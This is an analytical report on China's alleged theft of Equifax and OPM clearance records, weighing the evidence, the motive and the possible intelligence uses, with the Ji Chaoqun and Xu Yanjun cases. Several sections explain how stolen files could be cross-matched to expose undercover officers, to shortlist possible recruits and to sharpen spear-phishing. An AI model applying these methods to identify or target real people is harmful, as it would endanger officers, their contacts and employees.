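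The indictment gives much more detail than the US government has published about OPM, including dates, file names, commands and a named military unit. But a grand jury needs only probable cause to indict, and it normally hears only the prosecution's side. The published details point fairly clearly to people working from China, but the link to the PLA depends on evidence that prosecutors have not shown. The prosecutors are probably right about the PLA, since the United States had charged Chinese military hackers only once before and is unlikely to have named a unit and four of its members on a guess. The public case against each individual is weaker, especially against Wu.

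No court has tested the allegations. Bowdich conceded that the United States could not take the four defendants into custody, "Not today anyway", and none appears to have been arrested or tried by late 2026. They remain legally innocent. Two former Equifax employees did plead guilty, but to insider trading connected with the breach.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that China's embassy in Washington did not respond to a request for comment on the day of the announcement. The Chinese government later denied that the four had been involved. It would probably have denied this even if the charges were true, so the denial is only weak evidence that they are false.

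### What the espionage charge covers

In American law, "economic espionage" means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government or its agents, so the indictment's use of the term does not mean that it accuses China of hunting for spies. The trade secrets here were Equifax's compiled data and the designs of its databases. Byung Pak, the chief prosecutor in Atlanta, described a theft of proprietary information "for the benefit of the Chinese government" in *Chinese military personnel charged with computer fraud, economic espionage and wire fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia).

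To win on that charge, prosecutors would have to prove that the defendants intended or knew that the theft would benefit China or the PLA. They would not have to prove why the PLA wanted the records, and the indictment does not allege that anyone used the data to recruit or blackmail a person. The theft of the database designs is also weak evidence of motive, because any thief would have needed to learn how the tables were organised to find the Social Security numbers.

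The claim about intelligence came from Barr's speech, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*. He grouped the Equifax theft with those at OPM, Anthem and the hotel company Marriott, and said that such thefts "can feed" China's development of AI tools and "the creation of intelligence targeting packages". A targeting package is a file of what an intelligence service knows about someone it may want to approach. Barr described how the data could be used but gave no example of China using it that way.

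Bowdich was more explicit when asked about the danger to government officials. He called targeting packages "certainly a possibility" but added, "We have not yet seen that in this case, to our knowledge." Another reporter asked whether there was evidence that anyone was already using the information, which had been stolen two and a half years earlier, and he said there was not.

The officials also had to explain why the Equifax theft was a crime when American intelligence chiefs had treated the OPM theft as legitimate spying. Barr said that the United States does not normally charge foreign officers over traditional intelligence work abroad, but that this case was an exception because the thieves had taken civilians' data indiscriminately. When a reporter asked how the theft differed from American spying, Bowdich said that taking data on 145 million people "does not sound like a targeted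 intelligence activity to me".

The warning that the records could help Chinese spies is in some tension with the argument that their theft was not ordinary spying. Both could be true, because an intelligence service might collect data on far more people than it would ever want to approach and still intend to use it for intelligence. But the US government objected most clearly to commercial theft, so prosecutors had good reason to build an espionage charge around trade secrets whatever the PLA's purpose was.

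### What the missing sales suggest

Before the indictment, the best public clue to the thieves' motive was that the stolen data had not been found for sale. In February 2019, 17 months after Equifax announced the breach, CNBC interviewed eight experts, including some who search criminal markets for stolen records. Gizmodo Australia reported that criminals did not appear to be selling the Equifax data online. Equifax's security chief, Jamil Farshchi, said much the same in The Block's *Equifax’s stolen data has not been used for quick monetary gains*, and Begor told the Senate in March 2019 that the company had seen no evidence of increased identity theft. There was still no sign of a sale in May 2021.

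CNBC reported two explanations, according to a summary by WTSP, a Florida television station. Some people with law enforcement backgrounds thought criminals had the data but considered it "too hot" to sell. Those with intelligence backgrounds tended to think a foreign government had it and was using it to identify and recruit spies. BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, described another theory, in which a low-level hacker first found the way in. That would fit the unexplained visitors of March 2017, and it means criminals and a government could both have played a part.

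The absence of sales is decent evidence that the thieves were not ordinary criminals. Criminals would have had a strong reason to sell the payment cards before they expired. They could have waited longer to sell the Social Security numbers, but each year without a sale makes the "too hot" theory less convincing. To illustrate, if there were a one in ten chance that criminals would keep such a large collection off the market for this long, and a government would almost certainly do so, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the odds at about ten to one in favour of a government. Nobody knows the real chance for criminals, and the people watching the markets might have missed a private sale.

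The lack of reported fraud is weaker evidence than the lack of sales. As with the OPM files, fraud is hard to trace to one theft among many, so a modest amount of fraud using Equifax data could have gone unnoticed.

Even if the records' absence from criminal markets makes a government the likely thief, it does not show that the government was China's. The indictment is far better evidence of that. The absence also does not support the further claim in CNBC's report that a government was using the data to recruit spies, because the records would also have stayed off those markets if the PLA had copied them and never found a use for them.

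## How can stolen records expose a spy or point to a recruit?

The Equifax records would be most useful to a spy service for record linkage, which means joining files about the same person by matching a shared detail such as a name, birth date or identity number. One file might show that a woman has a security clearance, another that she has a brother in Nanjing, and a third where she lives now. A recruiter who joins all three knows whom to visit, where to find her and what to talk about.

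A Social Security number makes it easy to identify someone in stolen records because almost no two people share one. A name and birth date work nearly as well. Suppose 20,000 American men have the same name and their birthdays fall evenly over 60 years, or about 22,000 days. Someone who searches for one of them by name and birth date should expect to find him and about one other man, and a home town would usually tell them apart. If only 200 men had the name, the birth date would almost always be enough.

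Even partial names can help identify intelligence staff. In February 2025, to comply with a presidential order on cutting staff, the CIA sent OPM an unclassified email listing everyone it had hired in the previous two years by first name and the first letter of their surname. According to Sanger and Barnes (2025), in *C.I.A. Sent an Unclassified Email With Names of Some Employees*, one US official hoped that leaving out full surnames would protect the people listed. Former officials dismissed this because they thought a foreign service could work out the rest from driver's licence and car registration records, social media, and public data from the universities where the CIA recruits.

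A list of CIA officers' first names and last initials could have exposed one former senior official, who showed the journalist Shane Harris how. The official had worked undercover as a State Department employee, and more than 20 years earlier the congressional record had printed his full name when he joined the Foreign Service, the corps of American diplomats. Someone with the list could have matched his first name and last initial to that record. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Harris's account from *The Atlantic*.

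Diplomats' names are in print because the Senate approves their appointments. *How to Spot a Spook*, a 1974 magazine article by Marks, reported that more than 70 of the 121 names the State Department submitted for one class of diplomat in 1973 belonged to CIA officers. The printed list did not show which ones, but a second list with partial names of CIA officers would have narrowed it down considerably.

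The demonstration was easier than a real search, though, because the former official already knew which line to look for. A stranger searching with only a common first name and an initial would have found many matches and needed another clue to choose between them.

### A missing file as a clue

The OPM theft could also expose people whose records were not in the stolen files. OPM held SF-86 forms for real diplomats, but CIA officers posing as diplomats had usually gone through the CIA's own checks. China knows who works at American diplomatic posts on its territory because it grants their visas. Officials quoted in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. officials worry hacked data exposes spies posted in China* feared that Chinese intelligence would search the stolen files for each of those names and suspect anyone it could not find. CNN (2015) reported the same worry about National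 Security Agency and Defense Intelligence Agency staff posted to China.

Exposing an officer can endanger other people. Knake pointed out that if the Chinese also knew which of their officials had met the officer, they could uncover the CIA's sources (*The OPM Hack*). A former CIA officer told Lillis, Mattingly and colleagues that once a host country knows an embassy post belongs to the CIA, it will assume that earlier holders were officers too and retrace whom they met (*How Trump's government-cutting moves risk exposing the CIA's secrets*).

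People compared lists in this way long before anyone could steal them in bulk. Marks used two books published by the State Department. The Foreign Service List showed who served where and at what rank, and the Biographic Register summarised their careers. CIA officers under embassy cover held "Reserve" or "Staff" rank, never the rank of a regular Foreign Service Officer. Marks therefore looked for Reserve officers in political jobs, then checked the Register for gaps or time as an "analyst" with the Army, Navy or Air Force. He searched hundreds of names and found no genuine diplomat who had held such an analyst job. He used the method to name a CIA officer at the small American mission in Beijing. The State Department later stopped publishing the unclassified Register. Donovan (1976), in *Reflections on the End of the Register*, attributed this to "evident intelligence reasons".

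The Soviet KGB did this more thoroughly. In Salon's *How to explain the KGB's amazing success identifying CIA agents* (2015), the historian Jonathan Haslam describes how a KGB officer, Yuri Totrov, combed Soviet and allied files and American publications for patterns in CIA postings. He found 26 indicators, including that CIA officers started on higher pay than real diplomats, had gaps in their published biographies and worked in restricted parts of the embassy. A new officer also often took over the previous one's flat and drove the same make of car. Haslam argues that Totrov's method explains how the KGB identified CIA officers, which some people at the CIA had blamed on a Soviet mole.

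### The arithmetic in an invented embassy

In an invented example, an embassy has 300 American staff, of whom 20 are intelligence officers and 280 are real diplomats. None of the officers has a file in the stolen data, and 14 of the diplomats (5 percent) also lack one for ordinary administrative reasons. A search for missing files flags these 34 people and is right about 59 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for picking staff at random.

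A second sign, such as an odd gap in someone's published career, can narrow the list. Suppose that 80 percent of the officers and 10 percent of the diplomats show it, and that diplomats with missing files are as likely to show it as other diplomats. Of the 34 people already flagged, 16 officers and one or two diplomats would show it. That leaves about 17 people, 92 percent of them officers. Used alone, the second sign would flag 44 of the 300 staff, and only 36 percent of those would be officers.

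The calculation is easier to adapt if it uses odds. Before any search, the odds that a staff member is an officer are 20 to 280, or 1 to 14. A missing file is 20 times as common among officers as among diplomats, which raises the odds to 20 to 14. The career gap is eight times as common among officers, which raises the odds to 160 to 14, or about 11 to 1. Each further independent sign multiplies the odds, so several weak clues together can make it nearly certain that someone is an officer.

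Requiring both signs misses four of the officers. A counterintelligence service might therefore prefer to watch all 34 people and look for the second sign as it does so. It would waste effort on 14 diplomats, but 34 people are much easier to follow than 300. Mistakes could do far more harm to any local citizens who had innocently met one of those diplomats.

### What weakens the test

The table shows what happens to the invented embassy when the assumptions change.

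| Search and assumption | People flagged | Officers among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file only | 34 | 20 | 59% |
| Missing file and an independent second sign | About 17 | 16 | 92% |
| Missing file only, but 20 percent of diplomats lack files | 76 | 20 | 26% |
| Missing file only, but half of the officers have files | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| Missing file and a second sign that 60 percent of diplomats without files also show | About 24 | 16 | 66% |

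The share of real diplomats without files matters a great deal, and the 5 percent above is only a guess. Some evidence suggests that most diplomats' files were in the stolen data. In July 2015, the State Department told its staff that the OPM system had held their SF-86 forms and that the theft had affected them. AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, believed the breach had affected most employees of all the foreign affairs agencies.

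The State Department had never transferred its personnel records to the OPM facility, so a diplomat's absence from the 4.2 million stolen personnel records would mean very little. According to the State Department's *Cyber Intrusion Compromise of OPM Personnel Records* (2015), its security bureau also kept the investigation records of the people it had vetted. A search would therefore have to rely mainly on the questionnaires.

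Another OPM database would be useless for finding CIA officers posing as diplomats. OPM's *Federal Employment Reports* says this central workforce database excludes the CIA, but since March 2006 it has also excluded the Foreign Service. Anyone who searched it for missing names would suspect nearly every diplomat in an embassy.

The test also weakens if intelligence officers do have files, as those with earlier government jobs might. The CIA could give an officer all the paperwork for the cover job, including an SF-86. Knake doubted that the agency had overlooked the problem, since people on Twitter had worked it out within a week. His doubt is reasonable, but Totrov's success is a reason for caution because, if Haslam is right, the CIA left visible differences between its officers and real diplomats in place for years.

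A subtler problem is that several signs can share one cause. Several of Totrov's indicators came from differences between the hiring rules for CIA officers and those for real diplomats. Real diplomats had to join between the ages of 21 and 31 and take three months of training, and naturalised citizens had to wait at least nine years. A real diplomat who joined by an unusual route might break several of these rules at once and might also have an incomplete file. Counting each oddity as new evidence would make that diplomat look almost certainly like a spy. Surveillance is a better second source because it depends on different facts, such as who keeps arranging evening meetings out of town.

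Careless use of such signs can give absurd results. Time mocked an East German directory of more than 3,000 supposed CIA employees that included President Lyndon Johnson and a newspaper cartoonist. It also listed the composer Leroy Anderson, who had been an Army intelligence captain during the Second World War and the Korean War, but that service was weak evidence that he worked for the CIA.

Searching the stolen OPM files for spies would also have to work differently outside an embassy. Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, suggested in July 2015 that the files could help a country work out whether American visitors were really tourists. Most American tourists have never had an OPM file, so a missing one would reveal nothing. A more useful clue would be a file on someone who claimed to have no connection with the government.

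None of this shows whether China ran such a search on its list of embassy staff in Beijing, which is a separate question.

### From a name to a possible recruit

Finding a recruit is harder than finding a spy because so few of the people in the files would agree to help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100,000 cleared workers would agree to spy, and that half of those 10 have serious debts, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. A search for people in debt would produce about 5,000 names, including five willing recruits. That is about ten times better than choosing at random, but about 999 of every 1,000 people on the list would still refuse, and anyone who refused might also report the approach. Stolen records could help a recruiter decide whom to meet, but the recruiter would still have to learn most of what matters in person.

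The case of Ji Chaoqun shows some of this early work. *United States v. Ji Chaoqun* (St. Eve, 2024) says that an MSS officer met Ji at a career fair in January 2013, during his last year of university in China, and asked if he wanted to join a "confidential unit". Ji moved to Chicago that August to study electrical engineering, and the MSS paid for his flight. On a trip home that winter, he met Xu Yanjun, who worked for the Jiangsu State Security Department and specialised in stealing aviation secrets. Xu had told a colleague to introduce him as a professor. On the same trip, Ji texted his father that he had received $6,000 in cash.

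In August 2015, Xu asked Ji to buy background reports on eight people from Spokeo, Intelius and Instant Checkmate, three American data brokers that lawfully collect and sell personal information. On 30 August, Ji emailed him the eight reports under the subject line "Midterm test questions". *Criminal Complaint* (McKay, 2018), the FBI's sworn account of the case, describes all eight as naturalised US citizens born in Taiwan or China who worked in science and technology or had recently retired. At least seven worked for, or had recently retired from, defence contractors cleared for secret work. Ji later said the reports cost about $700 and he received about $1,000 in return, though the card payments in the complaint total only about $417. He bought a report on a ninth person a few weeks after the first eight.

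Xu had the names before Ji bought the reports, so he had already spotted the eight people and the reports were for assessing them. The complaint does not explain how Xu chose them or describe an approach to any of them. Xu's interest in them is not evidence that they did anything wrong.

The purchase looks odd if Xu's department was behind the OPM theft, because a year earlier the OPM intruders had copied files that contained far more than a data broker sells. Perhaps the department never had the files, since the public evidence for its role in the theft is thin. Or it may have helped steal them without giving them to officers like Xu, who were seeking aircraft technology.

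But Xu could have had the files and still wanted the reports. Some of the eight may never have filled in an SF-86, because not every employee of a cleared contractor has a clearance. OPM's copies also stopped in 2014, and a form from several years earlier might give an old address or employer. A commercial report might be more up to date.

Ji gave an undercover FBI agent a simpler reason in 2018, saying it was "inconvenient for them to make payments from China". That is plausible, because Spokeo accepted only American cards and Intelius blocked visitors from China. McKay thought Xu also wanted to avoid leaving a payment trail and was testing Ji's skills as an agent. If it was mainly a test, Xu may not have cared much about the reports' contents.

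Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the purchase is only weak evidence that Jiangsu lacked the OPM files. It does show that an intelligence officer was willing to use ordinary commercial data, at about $50 to $90 a report, to learn about people he might recruit.

In 2016 Ji joined the US Army Reserve through a programme that offered foreigners with useful skills a faster route to citizenship. On his SF-86, he denied any recent contact with a foreign government. He had a foreign intelligence contact to hide, and the threat of prison did not stop him from lying, though it may keep most applicants truthful. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States*, Ji planned to seek cybersecurity work at the CIA, the FBI or NASA to get into their databases.

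In September 2022, a jury found Ji guilty of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiring to do so and lying to the Army. In January 2023, the court sentenced him to eight years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in July 2024.

The case may not be typical of MSS work, since more careful officers would leave less evidence. Much of the evidence came from text messages in Xu's iCloud account, where he had also stored a form giving his job at the department. In Radio Free Asia's *US sentences Army Reservist to 8 years in prison for spying* (2023), Matthew Brazil, who has written a book on Chinese espionage, partly blamed the arrests of both men on "sloppy tradecraft".

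### An invitation on LinkedIn

Xu's trial showed how an intelligence service can approach someone once it has identified them as useful. In March 2017, David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in the company's composite fan blades for jet engines, received a message on LinkedIn. The sender claimed to run the international office of a Chinese aeronautics university and invited him to give a talk there, with his travel costs paid. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the ruling on Xu's appeal, describes what followed.

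Zheng accepted because he was planning to visit family in China anyway. He warned that he could not share GE's confidential information, but he did not tell the company about the invitation. Before leaving, he downloaded five of GE's restricted training files without permission. In China, his host introduced him to Xu, who was using a false name and claimed to work for a provincial science association. Zheng received $3,500 for his travel and talk, and Xu invited him to come back.

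James Olson, once the CIA's head of counterintelligence, testified that intelligence services everywhere recruit through the same step-by-step process, which he called the "recruitment cycle". The invitation let Xu take the first steps with little to lose if an engineer ignored it or told their employer, as many would have. By accepting, travelling and taking the money, Zheng revealed more about his willingness than a credit report or an SF-86 could have. The court's account describes offers of money and travel but no threats.

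The FBI interviewed Zheng in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate. He stayed in touch with Xu at the FBI's direction, and Xu asked him to bring his work computer to a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018. They found $7,000 in envelopes on him, and investigators later recovered photographs of Zheng and his family. A jury convicted Xu of conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets for China, and he received 20 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the verdict and sentence in 2024. China called the allegations against Xu "pure fabrications".

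Xu generally looked for people with ties to China, and he pursued experts at GE, Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran. McKay's complaint against Ji also describes an engineer with no security clearance, employed at a large aircraft engine company, whom Xu was trying to use. The engineer's details match Zheng's. If the engineer was Zheng, there may have been no SF-86 on him to steal, but Xu's colleague could still reach him through LinkedIn.

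## Why did sceptics doubt that the data would do much damage?

Xu's colleague reached Zheng through LinkedIn, and there is no sign that he needed a stolen file to do it. Some experts expected little harm from the OPM theft because they thought spies already had other ways to do most of what the files would help them do.

A sceptic could doubt that China would use the files, that using them would work (its searches might flag the wrong people, for example), or that occasional successes would do the United States much harm. These doubts are easily confused, but they need different evidence. A search of a copied database leaves no trace that the victim can see, so a lack of known cases is very weak evidence that nobody has run one. It is somewhat better evidence that the harm has been small, though governments keep such harm secret too. Even one success could matter a lot if it exposed an officer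 who was meeting a well-placed source.

Knake, the former White House cyber official, made the most detailed public case, mainly by questioning whether the harm would be large. He did not argue that China would leave the files unused.

### What Knake knew when he wrote

In *Data Breach at the Office of Personnel Management*, Knake doubted that China was responsible. In a later post, *Placing the Office of Personnel Management Hack in Perspective*, he called himself "a bit blasé" about the theft, but he was assuming that the intruders had not taken clearance files. He expected OPM to say so if they had. He made the same point on the radio in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* and blamed much of the "hysteria" on people who assumed the worst before anyone had confirmed it.

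When he wrote *The OPM Hack*, his fullest defence, OPM's official count was still 4.2 million, but news outlets were reporting that the intruders had also taken SF-86 data, perhaps on 18 million people. He therefore responded to the worse reports before OPM had confirmed them.

Knake did not change his mind when OPM announced the figure of 21.5 million that July. Feuerberg (2015), in *Seriousness of the OPM Data Breach Disputed*, reports that at a panel on 19 August Knake said of China's crimes in cyberspace that "this is the one that I am the least worried about". He had apparently dropped his doubt about who did it. But he was ranking the theft against others, such as the attacks on Google and Intel, and could have put it last while still thinking it serious.

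### Losses that a warning can repair, and losses it can't

Knake mainly argued that intelligence is about relative advantage. If the United States had never noticed the theft, it might have spent years working out why China knew so much about its people. Since it did notice, it could limit the damage and perhaps turn the theft to its own use. Sen (2015) reports in *Hacks and Attacks* that, at the August panel, Knake suggested telling China that its stolen data was worth less because it kept getting caught.

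The sceptics' doubts have some basis. The Business Standard's *Tech giants are giving China a vital edge in espionage*, a reprint of a 2020 Foreign Policy article by Zach Dorfman, quotes a senior US intelligence official on how the government used its knowledge of the thefts. Analysts tried to reconstruct what China held from OPM, Equifax, Anthem and Marriott, compared it with what they knew of China's interests, and briefed the people China seemed likely to target. People who have been briefed are probably harder to recruit or trick.

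But OPM did not notice the theft for more than nine months, and during that time whoever held the files had the advantage that Knake thought would have been disastrous. The government also did not know exactly what it had lost. Federal News Network reported that in September 2015 Clapper still said "we don't actually know what was actually exfiltrated" and described the public accounts as the worst case.

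Some losses are also permanent. An employee can change a stolen password, but not their fingerprints or family ties, such as having a brother in Nanjing. Fingerprints matter to spies because of border checks. RANE, a risk-analysis company, explained in October 2015 that many countries take travellers' fingerprints and compare them with others on file. If an intelligence officer arrives under a false name and the prints match an American's OPM record, even a perfect passport won't hide the officer's identity. Fake fingerprints can fool some systems, but they take time and money.

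The theft of fingerprints weakens Knake's claim that the data could not expose officers under non-official cover, who pose as businesspeople, tourists or others with no link to an embassy. An officer with earlier military service might well have had fingerprints in OPM's files. OPM had not yet announced that fingerprints were stolen when Knake wrote.

Knowing about a theft does not restore an officer's cover either. Officials told HeraldNet that the CIA had withdrawn officers from Beijing as a precaution, though the Director of National Intelligence later denied it. A withdrawal would protect the officers, but the CIA would lose their posts and contacts there. It would not protect a Chinese official who had met one of them years earlier, if Chinese counterintelligence had a record of the meeting. Catherine Lotrionte of Georgetown University, a former White House intelligence lawyer, raised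 the danger to such people when she answered Knake at the August panel.

Knake accepted that many CIA officers might spend the rest of their careers at desks, and that the United States might have to rely more on intercepted communications and published information, but he still thought the losses manageable. John Schindler, a former NSA officer quoted in *The OPM Breaches of 2014 and 2015* (Daswani and Elbayadi, 2021), thought they would take "decades to fix". The two may have disagreed partly about what counts as serious damage. An intelligence agency can keep working after losing many of its experienced officers in one country, but that is still a heavy loss, especially for people there who had trusted them.

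### Whether the CIA had protected its officers

Knake also argued that the CIA should have dealt with this danger long before. He compared the OPM records to pocket litter, the receipts and tickets that an officer carries to support a cover story, and reasoned that an agency careful about those should also have been careful about personnel files. In *The OPM Hack* he admitted that he did not know whether it had been. He was more confident at the August panel. Feuerberg reports that he found it "far-fetched" that the CIA would depend on OPM to protect its spies, or that China could identify them from the files. Neither account of the panel mentions new evidence for this.

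We can't be sure that the CIA did what it should have done. Knake wrote that if it had failed, the shame would be the CIA's. That may be right, but blaming the CIA does not reduce the harm. According to RANE, undercover officers' records might not have matched diplomats' records even if nobody had been careless, because the CIA and the State Department clear, hire, train and assign people in different ways. To prevent this, the two organisations would have had to build matching records from the start of each officer's career.

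RANE's account also partly supports the sceptics, because official cover was often weak already. Embassy staff usually knew who the CIA officers were, and local employees could often tell too. The CIA formally declared some of its officers to the host government, so that government already knew who they were. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, said in Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* that officers relied more on careful methods than on cover to protect their sources. Norman did not call the theft harmless, but said it "wasn't some kind of eye-opener" and that it confirmed new threats the CIA already knew about.

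A stolen database adds little about people the other side already strongly suspects. In the invented embassy, a missing file was 20 times as common among intelligence officers as among diplomats. If surveillance had already made Chinese counterintelligence 92 percent sure that someone was an intelligence officer, a missing file would raise that to over 99 percent, which would hardly change how it treated them. For a person with no other suspicious signs, a missing file would raise the probability from 7 percent to 59 percent. The theft was therefore a greater threat to the officers who had kept their cover best than to those China was already following.

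### Passwords and phishing

Many websites let people reset a forgotten password by answering personal questions, such as where they used to live. An SF-86 contains many of the answers. Knake agreed that the files could "certainly" help someone get past such questions, including those that a website draws from public records, but he argued that the questions had never been secure. Large consumer services were already offering two-factor authentication, which requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone. He had never come across a federal agency that used such questions for online password resets on anything critical.

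The RANE article's strongest argument is probably that a foreign government could already buy much of the information in the stolen files. Its author, who had investigated passport fraud, used commercial databases that returned a person's past addresses, vehicles, marriages and arrests from a name and a birth date. Stolen clearance files would still be more convenient for answering websites' security questions, since they collect the answers in one place and include some that no public record holds. But websites can stop relying on these questions, and the stolen answers would then no longer be useful for that purpose.

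He made a similar case about spear-phishing. He wrote that it was already behind most serious intrusions, and that LinkedIn and Facebook supplied plenty of personal detail. Companies were also getting better at training staff and spotting attacks. He thought the files would at most "make a bad problem worse".

How much the stolen files help an intruder depends on whom the intruder is after. Suppose that an ordinary tailored email fools one recipient in ten, that details from a clearance file raise this to one in five, and that the recipients respond independently. An intruder who wants any way into an organisation and writes to 20 people has an 88 percent chance of fooling at least one of them without the files and a 99 percent chance with them. The gain is small, so Knake's argument holds up well in this case. But for an intruder who needs one particular engineer, and has one attempt before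 the engineer grows suspicious, the files double the chance of success. They would also help an intruder who wants to stay hidden, because about ten emails would give the same chance of success as 20 without the files, and each email risks someone raising the alarm.

Knake's remaining argument was that blackmail has rarely made government employees give up secrets.

### Other people who expected little harm

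Charles Phalen, who led the bureau that took over background checks after the OPM theft, said in April 2017 that the theft was "less of a big deal holistically in terms of danger to people", according to Nextgov's *Greatest Damage from OPM Breach was to Government's Reputation* (2017). He thought the greater damage was to public trust. Mary Rose McCaffrey, a former head of security at the CIA, agreed and said, "It's all about the credibility". Both had far better access to secret information than most commentators, so their opinion deserves some weight. But Phalen's bureau needed people to keep filling in its forms, which gave him a reason to be reassuring. He also said that a top priority was to train employees to recognise an approach from a foreign service, so he evidently did not think the danger had gone.

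The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) went further and guessed that the theft would join other American scares that had "little or no serious results". It argued partly that identity theft is complicated and hard for criminals to repeat on millions of people. In February 2016 Fabius Maximus (2016) stood by the forecast, said the visible results so far were "zero", and noted that millions of federal employees had free credit monitoring. This is reasonable evidence about fraud but poor evidence about espionage, and officials had already described the withdrawal from Beijing.

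### Is stealing data easier than using it?

Another reason for doubt is that China may have stolen more data than it could sort. The political scientist Jon Lindsay called China's ability to absorb stolen data "questionable" in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), an article in *International Security*. The shorter version, *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015), attributes the problem to information overload and compartmentalisation, which means that separate offices do not share what they hold. Lindsay wrote that China struggled to profit even from foreign data it had obtained lawfully, "let alone make sense of petabytes of stolen data".

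Lindsay was writing about trade secrets, though his words could be read as a forecast about the OPM files. His policy brief came out in May 2015, before OPM announced the theft, and his example of technology that is especially hard to absorb was advanced fighter aircraft. Greg Austin, another specialist on Chinese cyber policy, supported Lindsay's conclusions in The Diplomat's *What the US Gets Wrong About Chinese Cyberespionage* (2015), but that dispute was also about commercial spying. *Article Review 38* (Pu, 2015), a largely favourable review of Lindsay's article, also discusses the limits of copying American technology. None of them claimed that China would be unable to use clearance files.

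Their argument applies only partly to personal files. A company with stolen engine drawings also needs the right alloys, machine tools and engineers who know what the drawings leave out, whereas a recruiter can simply read a stolen SF-86.

The OPM text was also much smaller than "petabytes". If all 21.5 million people had filled in the full 127-page form, with 2,000 characters on each page, the text would total about 5.5 terabytes, less than 1 percent of a petabyte. Scanned documents and fingerprint images would add to this, but a large government could easily have stored and searched the text in 2015.

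Reading every file at ten minutes each would keep about 1,800 analysts busy for a year. Looking up the 300 staff of the hypothetical embassy at the same pace would take one analyst 50 hours. The volume of data would therefore seriously hinder someone browsing the files for good recruits, but hardly hinder someone who started with a list of names.

Even a simple search needs clean records, because a misspelt name can make a file seem to be missing. In the Business Standard reprint, the senior intelligence official said that it took American analysts "forever" to prepare the OPM data for their own study of what China knew, even though the files were their own government's. This is decent evidence that the data was hard to sort, though it also shows that a determined service could do it.

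The separation between Chinese hacking groups may have mattered more. Jason Healey, another former White House cyber official, said at the August panel that Chinese spying had looked like the work of up to six groups doing different things at once. He was complaining about a lack of control rather than a lack of skill. But groups that worked so separately may not have shared what they stole, so the OPM and Equifax records might not have been combined.

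A fair amount of evidence suggests that China worked on these problems. A former senior NSA official told Foreign Policy that between about 2010 and 2012, Chinese agencies went from only stealing large datasets to also sifting them rapidly. US officials also saw intelligence facilities being built near language and data-processing centres. If those dates are right, the change was under way before the OPM theft and before Lindsay's article appeared.

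The Business Standard reports that Chinese spy services ordered private technology companies to process stolen data, including the OPM files, and return it, according to current and former US officials. William Evanina, then the top US counterintelligence official, said on the record that such companies "play a key role in processing this bulk data", but only unnamed officials said that they handled the OPM files. One official mentioned Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest internet companies, as examples of companies that China could call on for help. Neither responded to requests for comment. The article also describes arguments between companies and spy services, and employees who resented the extra work.

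More recent evidence is easier to check but less direct. Hoover Institution (2023) used the Chinese Communist Party's own documents to describe a national effort to gather and use data. Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, discuss documents from a data centre at Jinan University in Guangzhou, which keeps a database on overseas Chinese. They describe the database as part of a Party effort to find leading semiconductor experts of Chinese descent and win them over. This comes close to using computers to spot recruits, though the database may not contain any stolen records. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, finds that Chinese security bodies increasingly use AI to manage threats to the regime, but that work is mostly domestic policing.

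In *Machine Overmatch*, Ruiz (2026) argues that machine learning can map people's social and professional ties faster than any human team, and that even a moderately accurate picture of someone can save an intelligence recruiter time and risk. But she also reports that China still has trouble joining datasets that differ in form, and that modelling a foreign society in real time is still only a goal.

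The capacity argument only partly applied to the OPM files in 2015, and it has become weaker since. Anyone who kept a copy of the files can search them again with better tools, although the addresses and jobs in them are now more than a decade old. Better tools would do less to shorten the work that follows a search. For example, more than a year after first writing to Zheng, Xu's side was still trying to get his work computer.

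## What uses of the stolen data have been reported, and how good is the evidence?

In 2015, two senior American officials gave almost opposite answers about whether anyone had used the stolen files. *China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies* (Bennett and Hennigan, 2015), published in the Los Angeles Times on 31 August, reports that William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, answered "Absolutely" when the reporters asked whether foreign adversaries had used hacked data against American operatives. On 10 September, Clapper told the House Intelligence Committee, "Thus far we haven't seen any evidence of their usage of that data", according to a transcription by the blog emptywheel (2015). Evanina's centre was part of Clapper's office, so rivalry between agencies does not explain the difference.

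Clapper was talking only about the OPM data, while Evanina meant a collection that included clearance applications, airline records and medical insurance forms. Evanina was also talking about Russia as well as China, so his answer could be true even if nobody had used the OPM files.

However, Bennett and Hennigan also reported that US officials had seen evidence that the MSS had combined the OPM files with records from Anthem and United Airlines. The Washington Examiner's *Intel officials* quotes Clapper as saying that he had not seen the data used "in a nefarious way", but he may not have counted combining files as nefarious if he regarded the theft as ordinary spying. Most likely, American agencies had signs that China was organising the data but could not trace any harm to OPM. Evanina's "absolutely" still goes further than that, unless he was thinking of harm that came from other data.

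Chris Stewart, a Republican on the committee, thought Clapper was downplaying the theft. According to SC Media's *Clapper tells committee OPM data hasn’t been used, but threat remains*, Stewart objected that officials could not know whether anyone was using the files maliciously. The blogger at emptywheel wondered whether the agencies were looking for the wrong kind of use, since Clapper had also said that they had so far only speculated about how someone might use the data. Both objections are fair, especially so soon after OPM found the intrusion.

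### A "compromised" network and a disputed withdrawal

Two unnamed US officials told Bennett and Hennigan of the Los Angeles Times that hacked data had compromised at least one secret network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover operatives abroad. This was the newspaper's most specific claim. It might mean that Chinese officers had approached the network's members, or only that China held files it could use to identify them.

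When a PBS News Hour interviewer asked Bennett that day what "compromised" meant, he described people with ordinary jobs and security clearances who occasionally moonlighted for the intelligence agencies. He said officials had evidence that China had the information and was using it, but added, "We don't know exactly how they are using it." He mentioned an official warning about strangers at airports who seem to have a lot in common with a traveller, but gave no example of such a meeting.

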